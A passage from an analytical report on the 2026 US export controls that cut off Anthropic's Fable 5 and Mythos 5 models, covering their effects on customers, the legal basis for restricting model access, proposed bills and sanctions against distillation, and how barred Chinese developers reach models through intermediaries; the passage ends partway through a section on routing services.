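The link to distillation comes from a single report, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). It cites one person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti does not identify the group or explain how it got in. He adds that China "could also attempt" to copy the model through distillation, but does not attribute that worry to the source or to any official. Anthropic says the White House never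 raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. Semafor, which published the story, later connected it to the Korean carrier SK Telecom, which may have been the China-linked group.

Stopping distillation was at most one of several motives for the cutoff, and perhaps not a motive at all. The government had a recent reason to consider distillation that week, because Anthropic had written to two senators on 10 June about Alibaba's alleged campaign. But the government left Anthropic's other models on sale, including those that distillers had been using, and the safeguards and promises that Anthropic announced when the controls ended were about hacking.

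Some of Anthropic's defenders suspected that the cutoff was politically motivated. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration had responded by labelling it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. Officials told Axios that the company had failed to communicate, and one said, "They screwed us."

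### Who lost access

Chinese companies lost no authorized access, because Anthropic already refused to serve them. Any that used false accounts lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, but could still query older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. Nearly everyone the order cut off was American or from a friendly country.

Anthropic said it was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Businesses that used it through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as direct customers, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and no other supplier could step in. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey paper on dependence on foreign AI models, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write that companies that had built the models into their daily operations had to stop mid-task. They add that customers in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their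 contracts.

Parts of the American government lost access too. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some of the agency's analysts could no longer use Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements. An American official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks with permission to find weaknesses, were among those who lost access. The teams had been authorized to use the model through Project Glasswing. The NSA had reportedly lobbied for controls, and it lost a defensive tool because of them.

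By then Glasswing had grown to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 was meant for these organisations. The American ones on Lutnick's list got it back after two weeks, while those abroad waited longer. In Britain the Labour MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, complained that researchers had been studying the new model and hospitals had been piloting it when a foreign government switched it off.

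Anthropic's own foreign employees could not legally use Mythos 5 until the letter of 26 June, or Fable 5 until the controls ended on 30 June. Such a rule locks out a smaller share of engineers than Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) claim in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They argue that it locks out most engineers at American AI companies, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading ones were born abroad. But many people born abroad have become citizens or permanent residents, whom the law does not treat as foreign persons. Nobody has published the share of staff who would actually be locked out.

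### Where customers turned

Competitors reacted within a day. On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders. The next day the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser, of Stanford University and the consultancy Four Corners Analysis, say all three announcements were responses to the order.

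The order probably helped Z.ai and Rio advertise their models, and it may have influenced when they released them. But nobody trains and releases a large model overnight, so Z.ai's GLM-5.2 must have been nearly finished when Lutnick signed his letter, and Rio's model very likely was too. The benefit to Z.ai was especially awkward for the US government because American agencies later accused the company of distilling Claude.

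Governments were already building on Chinese models before June. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both use Qwen. Their article appeared on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, too soon for either project to have started because of it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser's most striking figure comes from the routing service OpenRouter. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have had causes other than the order, such as low prices and better Chinese models, because it began about a year and a half earlier. Comparing the weeks just before and after 12 June would be far more informative, but they don't do so. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily because they don't have to change suppliers.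 A hospital or bank with a long contract and its own security reviews would switch much more slowly.

Some changes do trace back to the order. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said American companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. France cited the withdrawal when it announced it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic firm. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, called American power over essential technology a "kill-switch".

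The think tank CEPA argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and that the ban made open models more attractive because no country can suddenly switch them off. This is plausible, but customers who buy a backup usually keep the original supplier, and there is little sign of a mass departure. Anthropic opened an office in Seoul on 17 June, while the ban was in force, and signed an agreement with South Korea's science ministry that named SK Telecom among its local partners.

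Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Copying the frontier AI companies would be much harder than building Galileo. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. The paper therefore advises governments to spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that can run other people's models, rather than try to train frontier models themselves. It also recommends that important users have two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight model they have already downloaded, and that they practise switching to it.

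This kind of fallback has limits, which matter most for the security work that Mythos 5 was meant to do. British and American government evaluators tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model released in July, on 41 recent flaws in browser software. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, whereas the best closed models, running with their safeguards off, did so on an average of about 20 flaws. Kimi K3 is also so large that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. The United States might also restrict the fallback itself. By July it was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, which is why the paper favours stored weights over a hosted service.

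Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from one case, and that June 2026 may prove to be an exception. They expect otherwise, because governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a short list of government-approved partners, on the same day that Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos.

### Whether the danger justified the order

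The case for the order starts with Anthropic's own warnings. The company had reported that the April version of Mythos found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and it described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards, and Anthropic had said that someone would probably find a way to bypass them broadly eventually. A government that learns of a way around the safeguards can't tell within hours how broadly it works. On this view, a short interruption was reasonable while the government found out.

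An administration official told Axios that any model at least as dangerous as Mythos would have to go through the government so that agencies could strengthen their own defences first. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, accept that a model like Mythos could help an attacker against fragile banks and infrastructure if its guardrails failed. Around the same time, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier models could sharply change the threat from hackers within months.

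A widely repeated piece of evidence for the danger is weaker than it first appeared. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The Economist's defence editor later reported that, according to an American official, Warner had misunderstood and the work was an authorised test of internal networks. A successful test would still be worrying, but it is different from a model breaking into secret networks from outside.

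Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organised by Stamos, asking the government to reverse the order. According to SC Media, they argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5. They were much more convincing on the narrower point that the ability Amazon unlocked was ordinary code review, which other models on sale could do and defenders rely on every day. Moussouris added that any fix that stopped a model from finding flaws for attackers would also make it less useful to the people who repair them. The extra false alarms from Anthropic's new classifier partly support her claim.

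Much of the technical evidence against the order comes from Anthropic or people it consulted. Anthropic says, however, that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government has never published its own technical case, and it lifted the controls after a fix aimed at one technique. If officials had found a deeper problem, they would presumably have asked for more than that fix.

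An export control was also an odd remedy for a jailbreak. An American criminal could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a foreign one, and the letter would not have blocked the American. The control dealt with the jailbreak only because Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans. It made more sense as a response to the fear of foreign military intelligence, but it treated a British hospital the same as a Chinese intelligence service.

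Even people who want the government to have this power objected to how it acted. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. Woodward and Rogoyski ask for published criteria and a way to keep allied defenders connected when general access stops. The Commerce Department defended its speed, and a spokesman said it had worked diligently for two weeks to keep America in the lead while protecting its security. The Council on Foreign Relations blames the improvisation on Congress, which has passed no comprehensive AI law, leaving officials to stretch export controls to cover AI. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the June letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

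## What can American law restrict or punish?

The June order depended on a new claim by the Commerce Department that letting a foreigner query a model counts as exporting it. If the claim is right, officials can already cut off a distiller, a reseller or a whole country by writing to the provider. Otherwise, they need new powers from Congress or have to use sanctions, which rest on a different law.

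### Whether answering a question is an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology, which they call "items." They apply both to shipments abroad and to "deemed exports," in which a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. To treat a conversation with Claude as an export, the government therefore has to show that the model is an item and that using the model releases it to the user.

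The law firm Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes both claims as novel. Commerce had earlier claimed power over a model's weights and source code, but never over the model itself. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 law behind the EAR, defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another product. Plans for a jet engine clearly qualify. For Fable 5 to qualify, someone would have to name the product it is necessary for, and the June letter named none. The EAR's own definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from at least 1996, long before frontier AI models existed.

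Release is even harder to show. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, and that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily do so. "Potential access", where somebody could obtain the technology but hasn't, does not reveal it. A foreign visitor who walks past a machine on a factory floor doesn't learn how to build one. A Fable customer sees even less, because the model stays on the provider's servers. But when an Anthropic engineer works directly with the weights, that probably is a release, according to Harvard Law Review. The June order therefore had a stronger legal basis for restricting some of Anthropic's foreign staff than for restricting its customers.

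In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also taken the view that using software on somebody else's computer is not an export so long as the customer receives no technology or source code. On this view, a French architect who runs American design software in a web browser hasn't imported the software. According to Mayer Brown, companies rely widely on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June. An agency can change how it reads its own rules, but BIS took its new position without withdrawing these opinions.

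The government would most likely reply that access to a model might amount to release over time, because a rival with enough of its answers can train another model that does much of what the original does. Harvard Law Review compares this with how the EAR treat ordinary programs. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer converts it into object code, which they mostly can't. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, though the work is slow and difficult, and the EAR still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make access to object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

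The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't directly answer the case of a customer in Shanghai, because the exclusion covers foreigners inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is still an export. The government has a different problem with that customer, since no part of the model crosses the border. Distillation may harm American interests as much as a copy would, but the EAR regulate the transfer of items, and a rival's improvement isn't an item.

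Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a single answer may be controlled technology avoids the dispute over what counts as a release, because each answer clearly reaches the user. But the theory doesn't justify the June letter, which required a licence for the two models and didn't mention their outputs. Answers that nobody has requested yet also closely resemble the potential access that BIS had said was not a release.

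Providers have another possible defence, because the EAR exempt software that its maker has distributed widely to the public. Anthropic could plausibly invoke this exemption, according to Harvard Law Review. The argument seems weak for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. It doesn't seem strong for Fable 5 either, because Anthropic had sold access to the model for three days without giving anyone a copy.

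Mayer Brown offers a broad and a narrow reading of what the government did. On the broad reading, any company might need licences if its AI service has foreign users or its foreign employees maintain AI systems. On the narrow reading, BIS was only trying to control what the two models could output about hacking. The narrow reading is easier to defend, but a control that narrow would do little against distillation, because most of what distillers ask for has nothing to do with hacking.

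### The legal basis of the June letter

Commerce could act within a day because it used an "is informed" letter, with which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can confidentially notify one company in writing that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, describes the result as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

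The letter cited two provisions. One, in ECRA, lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It suits a new and possibly dangerous model quite well, and neither Harvard Law Review nor Mayer Brown describes it as limited to certain countries. But an export control law can only control exports, so the provision helps only if access to a model counts as an export.

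The other provision, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave BIS some factual basis for seeing such a risk, given what the models could reportedly do. But the firm considers it unprecedented to use this rule to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Harvard Law Review makes a similar objection and adds that the letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

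A defender of the order could answer that a licence requirement for China alone would be easy to avoid, because somebody in Singapore or London can open an account and pass the login to a Chinese intelligence officer within seconds. This is a reasonable argument for covering some third countries, but not for covering a British hospital or a Canadian programmer. If it justified covering them, it would also justify a worldwide ban on almost anything a customer can use over the internet.

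BIS normally controls a product by adding it to its control list, with a technical description that applies to every maker. The Biden-era entry for model weights did not help in June, because the Trump administration had rescinded the rule behind it or, by Mayer Brown's account, had decided not to enforce it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a new entry in a holding category for items not yet on the list, once it has decided which technical features concern it. That would at least treat Anthropic's competitors equally and let them see the threshold in advance, but it would still leave open whether a customer who asks the model a question receives the listed item.

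Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and American maker of litigation software, took these arguments to court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has Canadian developers. According to *被切断AI模型访问，Anthropic客户起诉美国政府* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, Legion said it had instantly lost the newest tool its core development depended on, and called the damage immediate, irreparable and a threat to its survival. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA. It also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and is protected by Congress from some economic sanctions.

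Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. No ruling or dismissal has been publicly reported since. Courts usually decline to judge an order that no longer has any effect, though they sometimes make an exception when the government could easily repeat it. The case may therefore end without deciding whether access is an export. Commerce could then use the same theory in its next letter, and the company receiving that letter would again have only hours to decide whether to comply.

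### What the Entity List can and can't do

Restricting named companies is a much narrower approach. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that may receive American items only under licence, and its default is often to refuse the licence. CNAS wants BIS to add foreign routing services and transfer stations (resellers that serve customers the provider refuses, mostly in China) if they carry distillation traffic. Others want BIS to list the Chinese developers themselves.

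A listed company loses legal access to American chips, software and equipment, but it may not lose access to American models. CNAS notes that BIS doesn't treat cloud computing or answers sent through an API as items under the EAR, so a provider that answers a listed company's questions may not be exporting anything to it. The listing would still oblige providers to screen customers more carefully, and few would want to be known for serving a listed company. But Anthropic already refuses Chinese customers, and distillers get around this by hiding who they are. A reseller has even less to fear from being listed, because it mainly needs rented servers and a supply of accounts, and its owners can start again under a new name.

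This seems inconsistent with the June letter. The licence requirement CNAS proposes would cover every item subject to the EAR, however harmless. If access to Fable 5 is an export of an item, Anthropic would need a licence to answer a listed company's questions, and the gap in the Entity List would disappear. If it isn't, the gap exists and the June order lacked a legal basis. If the government won its June argument that access is an export, it could use the Entity List against particular distillers, so it has a reason to defend that argument even if it never wants another worldwide ban.

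Zhipu is the closest test of whether listing deters companies. Commerce put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military, and in 2026 Anthropic accused it and other companies of distilling Claude. The listing had nothing to do with distillation, so Zhipu couldn't have got off the list by stopping. Still, the case suggests that a company already cut off from American goods has little more to lose from this penalty.

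BIS seems to have held back from using the list for distillation. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that BIS had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer for distillation by mid-October, despite two months of speculation that it would.

Subsidiaries create a further gap, because a company on the Entity List may own dozens of others that aren't on it. In September 2025 BIS issued an affiliates rule. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) describes it as extending a listed company's restrictions to the firms it owns, with a 50% shareholding threshold. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, after trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

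In December 2026, Anthropic's own ban on companies with majority Chinese ownership goes further than the government's rule on subsidiaries. Reinstating the government's rule would help against a distiller that opens an account through its Singapore subsidiary, but not against one that buys access from an independent reseller, because the two have no ownership link.

### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would address the gap directly. It would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to items under the EAR, and CNAS reads it as covering both cloud services and the APIs through which customers query models. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS presumably doesn't have this power yet, since members of Congress think it needs a new law. The inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a law to settle a doubt. Even without the Act,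 BIS has been able to regulate overseas computing by restricting chips according to whom a data centre serves. That works because the chips have to be exported, whereas querying a model on servers in Virginia involves no such shipment.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) targets distillation itself. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how it would work. The Secretary of Commerce would regularly assess which companies linked to countries of concern have extracted American models' abilities, and which businesses supply networks of fraudulent accounts. The original text gave this job to the State Department. A committee of government agencies would then have to vote on adding each of them to the Entity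 List, and the president could impose sanctions. Commerce would publish a list of attackers, and owners of closed models could volunteer information to the department.

The bill would force officials to make decisions they can now put off indefinitely. But it wouldn't change what an Entity List placement does, so a provider might still lawfully answer a listed company's questions unless Congress also passed the Remote Access Security Act or the president used sanctions. IAPS lists other gaps. The bill doesn't protect providers from antitrust or privacy claims if they share what they know about distillers, and it doesn't stop federal agencies from using models built through distillation. It also requires assessments only once a year for three years, even though a model can be out of date within months.

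Some critics think the bill goes too far, mainly because it relies on breaches of terms of service, according to 何 (2026) in the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. These private contracts differ between companies and can change at any time, so a provider could in effect rewrite the grounds for a federal penalty. The critics want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also object that Commerce could publicly name a company based on an American competitor's account of what happened, and want the department to publish a summary of the evidence in each case.

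The second complaint is more serious. The bill penalizes only companies connected to a country of concern, so an American start-up or a European university could not be sanctioned over a contract. A Chinese company has no such protection, and almost all the published figures on distillation come from the firms that compete with it. Summarizing the evidence would take Commerce little effort, though the department might have to leave out details that would help distillers avoid detection.

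Neither bill appears to have become law. In mid-November, Hansen's article in a student political journal, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283. In early December the House included three export-control bills in its annual defence bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). All three concern chips or the machines that make them.

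*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a milder proposal, also from lawmakers. The October bill would have the government's standards institute, NIST, help companies counter distillation. One of its sponsors complained that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. A bill like this should be much easier to pass, since it neither restricts nor punishes anyone.

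### Sanctions under emergency powers

The president can act without any of these bills. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat, freeze foreigners' property and forbid Americans to deal with them. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, carries out such orders. IEEPA covers transactions more generally, so it matters much less whether a model's answer counts as an export. OFAC's sanctions on Russia already forbid Americans to provide certain cloud-based services.

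CNAS proposes an IEEPA order limited to distillation, with two possible penalties. The milder one would only forbid American companies to provide computing or model access to a named developer. The harsher one, a full block, would freeze the developer's American assets and bar Americans from almost any business with it. Under OFAC's 50% rule, a block also covers subsidiaries, so it would reach them even while BIS's affiliates rule is suspended.

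CNAS is inconsistent about how much such an order could do. It writes in one passage that the order would give the government "immediate and independent authority" to stop Americans from answering designated companies' questions, but in another that neither the Entity List nor IEEPA could fully prevent this without the Remote Access Security Act. The first view fits the Russian precedent better, at least for providers in the United States.

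The main legal risk is the protection for informational materials that Legion invoked, which Congress added to IEEPA through the Berman Amendment. ECRA has no equivalent. If a model's answers count as informational materials, a sanctioned developer could argue that the Treasury has no power to stop Anthropic from sending it text. Partly for this reason, according to the Harvard Law Review, IEEPA is an even shakier basis than the EAR for the June cutoff. A narrow order against distillers would be easier to defend in practice. Legion was an ordinary customer with a sympathetic story, but a Chinese developer would have to argue in an American court for its right to use a service that had already banned it, and the provider would probably side with the government.

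### Punishing distillers instead of blocking them

A control on access works only if the provider recognises a distiller before answering its queries. Punishment can come months later, when investigators have compared records from several providers and the student model is on sale. Punishment also doesn't restrict legitimate customers. Few companies can train a leading model, and those that can are large, well known and usually keen to sell abroad. They should therefore be easier to find than the thousands of accounts they may have used.

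CNAS proposes that the government escalate in steps. It would first put full sanctions on the resellers and forbid Americans to provide AI services to the Chinese developers. It would warn Beijing and the developers which conduct would bring further penalties. If the developers continued that conduct, it would put full sanctions on them too. CNAS drew on legal analysis by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute, who had earlier worked out a similar phased plan.

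Holding back the harshest penalty makes sense, because a company that has already suffered it has no reason to stop. But the early steps may be too weak. Chinese developers that use Claude through false accounts have no lawful access to lose under a services ban, although they might lose other American AI and computing services. A full block would hurt Alibaba and Xiaomi, which do business around the world, much more than a smaller developer that earns most of its money in China. Blocking Alibaba would also harm American investors and merchants who have nothing to do with AI, which makes the threat less believable.

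Other laws could support penalties. CNAS considers that using false credentials to get into American systems may be wire fraud and may break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. But prosecutors would have to reach defendants in China or Hong Kong, few of whom will travel to the United States to stand trial. IAPS favours using a 2022 law that allows sanctions for serious theft of trade secrets, and wants Congress to declare that distillation counts. Without such a declaration, it looks difficult to argue that distillation is theft of trade secrets, since a provider sells its model's answers to anyone who pays. The argument is stronger for reasoning that the provider hides from customers.

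So far, the American government has mostly accused distillers rather than punished them. On 23 April the White House science office issued a memorandum describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", run mainly from China. The office promised to share information with American companies, develop good defensive practices and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. It also acknowledged that distillation has legitimate uses. IAPS calls the memorandum a meaningful first step but criticises it for naming no penalties and for ignoring the advanced chips that distillers need to use what they collect.

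Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reports that in July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3. Because of the June cutoff, Fable 5 had by then been on public sale for less than a month in total. If the accusation is accurate, Moonshot either needed only a few weeks of access or had some other means of access. Days later the Chinese state newspaper China Daily ran the headline *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). In September the security agencies issued their advisory against six developers. Over five months US officials had gone from accusing unnamed foreign entities to listing companies, models and dates, but according to Zhou, the executive branch had still not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation as of October.

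### Whether pressure makes distillation worse

In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Lawfare, 2026), Sun argues that tighter controls strengthen the incentives for distillation. When the United States restricts chips, Chinese developers depend more on domestic computing, which their government subsidises. An economic zone in Beijing repays 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30% if it doesn't, while Hangzhou repays 30% and 20%. Companies that rely on these subsidies have more reason to pursue the state's goals, and they need strong models to earn more support. Distillation is one way to get those models. Washington then responds with still tighter controls, which make developers even more dependent on subsidised computing.

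Sun also describes the case of Manus, an AI company that built its product on American models including Claude. Manus moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and agreed to a $2 billion sale to Meta. China barred its founders from leaving the country and in April 2026 ordered the parties to call off the deal. Sun takes this as a sign that Chinese AI companies can't easily escape the state's incentives, whatever American penalties they face.

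Sun's argument is persuasive about chips but less so about distillation, because every turn of the cycle depends on restricting hardware. A services ban on a company that had distilled Claude wouldn't take away any chips, so it wouldn't push the company toward subsidised ones, as an Entity List placement or a full block would. Sun admits that it is unresolved whether subsidies drive distillation or companies distil simply because American models are easy to reach, but he maintains that penalties feed the cycle in either case. He also accepts that enforcement can close off particular routes and deter people who see others prosecuted. If it closed off distillation, he expects companies to turn to their own research, open-weight models and licensed technology. That would meet the goal of stopping unauthorised distillation, though not the goal of stopping China's progress in AI.

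China's government rejects the premise of these restrictions because it regards distillation as a standard technique. Its wide use is a good argument against penalising distillation itself, but not against penalising fraudulent accounts. The bill's critics in the United States want to define the offence around such accounts.

China's threat of countermeasures probably does more to restrain Washington than its argument about technique does. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the longer suspension of the affiliates rule to the trade truce. The day BIS's extension took effect, China announced that it would keep its own export controls on 16 American entities suspended for another two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) presents this as implementing an agreement from the two governments' eighth round of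 trade talks. Both suspensions last until about 10 January 2027. Sanctioning Alibaba or Moonshot before then would put both suspensions at risk, so officials who care more about trade than about distillation would have a strong reason to oppose it.

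## How do barred developers get access through other companies?

A Chinese developer that an American provider won't serve can often reach the same model through another business. It may own a subsidiary in a country where the provider sells, rent the model from a cloud company, use a routing service, or buy from resellers known as transfer stations. Some of this trade is lawful and some depends on fraud. The intermediaries vary widely in how much they know about the end user, and many would lose money by reporting it.

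### Subsidiaries abroad

In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon has put all three parent companies on its 1260H list of firms it accuses of ties to China's military. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sales were still legal. The list restricts what the Defense Department itself can buy, and export controls on AI don't cover the subsidiaries of companies on it, as the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) explains.

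The three leading American providers have different rules. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* reports that OpenAI doesn't offer its models inside China but sells to "certain companies" with Chinese owners, in countries where it thinks it can apply safeguards and monitor misuse. It's unclear whether OpenAI allows access in Hong Kong. Il Sole 24 Ore includes the city among the places where Chinese subsidiaries get access, but the Atlantic Council says OpenAI restricts access there. Google sells in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation, and admits that sophisticated actors can get around geographic restrictions. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries.

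A provider that sells openly to a subsidiary has a contract and a company name, and it can look up the parent. It can't see whether the subsidiary passes the answers to a team that trains models. Helping a competitor could cost the provider far more than one account is worth, so it has a strong reason to act on suspicious traffic. In June OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation and reported the matter to the American government. It disclosed the suspension after the Financial Times contacted it in July, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. Selling openly presumably made it easier for OpenAI to connect those users with Alibaba.

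A Chinese-owned office in Singapore isn't suspicious in itself. Ang (2026) quotes Gunja Garg, who works with AI companies from China, Korea and Japan, as saying they all use Singapore as a hub. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both opened labs there. A ban on Chinese-owned subsidiaries would therefore exclude many businesses that have never tried to train a rival model.

Anthropic has accepted that cost. When it announced its ownership rule in September 2025, it argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where they operate or what their staff want. The Decoder reported that the rule could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. But in early July 2026 the Financial Times found that several Chinese companies were still using Claude. Ant, a financial company, had given employees corporate Claude accounts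 through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. The Free Press Journal reports that these practices broke Anthropic's terms but apparently didn't break American or Chinese law.

An engineer who uses Claude to write code isn't distilling it, and the arrangements at Ant and ByteDance look more like ordinary office use than the collection of training data. But they show that a provider's ownership rule can fail to keep out even large, well-known companies.

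Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants to keep the most advanced models from companies based in China, wherever they access them. That would make something like Anthropic's rule law for every provider. The Atlantic Council doubts that controls that name specific companies and countries can keep up, and compares the problem to the spyware trade. When Israel's export controls restricted the spyware company QuaDream, the company set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers.

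The comparison is useful but imperfect, because QuaDream was a seller escaping its own government's rules. In the AI trade, the buyer is trying to get around the rules, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic remain under American law. The US government can therefore regulate each sale through the American seller, provided the seller can find out who the buyer is.

### Cloud companies

A cloud company that serves a model sees the customer's account, payments, prompts and answers, while the model's developer may see little or none of this. A distiller can split its prompts between, for example, OpenAI's own API, Microsoft and Amazon, so that each company sees only part of the campaign.

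The developer's rules still formally apply. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google's cloud forbade customers to train competing models and limited use to countries that Anthropic supports. The Decoder notes that the later ownership rule also covers organisations that get Claude through a cloud company. But Anthropic can't easily detect breaches in traffic it doesn't see, and some of the Chinese companies in the Financial Times report had used Claude through foreign subsidiaries with accounts on Microsoft's Azure.

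Cloud companies earn money by offering many developers' models, including open-weight ones from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. CNAS argues that this gives them less reason than a developer to care whether any one model keeps its lead. That is probably too simple for Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and would share its losses. Cloud companies' privacy promises to customers are a more general obstacle. CNAS thinks these promises may limit how a cloud company can use signs of distillation, even internally, and that the company's security and sales teams may each have only some of the evidence. Contracts between cloud companies and developers can also leave unclear who should stop a distillation campaign.

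Companies still share some information. Anthropic says that industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped it attribute some of the campaigns it reported in February. It also shares technical signs of distillation with cloud providers. According to CNAS, more regular sharing is legally risky because companies aren't sure what they can share under antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits the disclosure of customers' communications.

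Cloud companies take action against resellers when their customers are the victims. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on Azure. People used the service to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. The harm to a cloud company is much less obvious when a distiller pays for access through a subsidiary that looks respectable.

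### Routing services

Routing services such as OpenRouter and Eden AI have many legitimate customers. A software company may use one to send each question to the cheapest suitable model, or to switch automatically when a provider has an outage. The service sends questions under its own credentials, so the provider can't tell who asked them. It may also divide one customer's questions among several providers.

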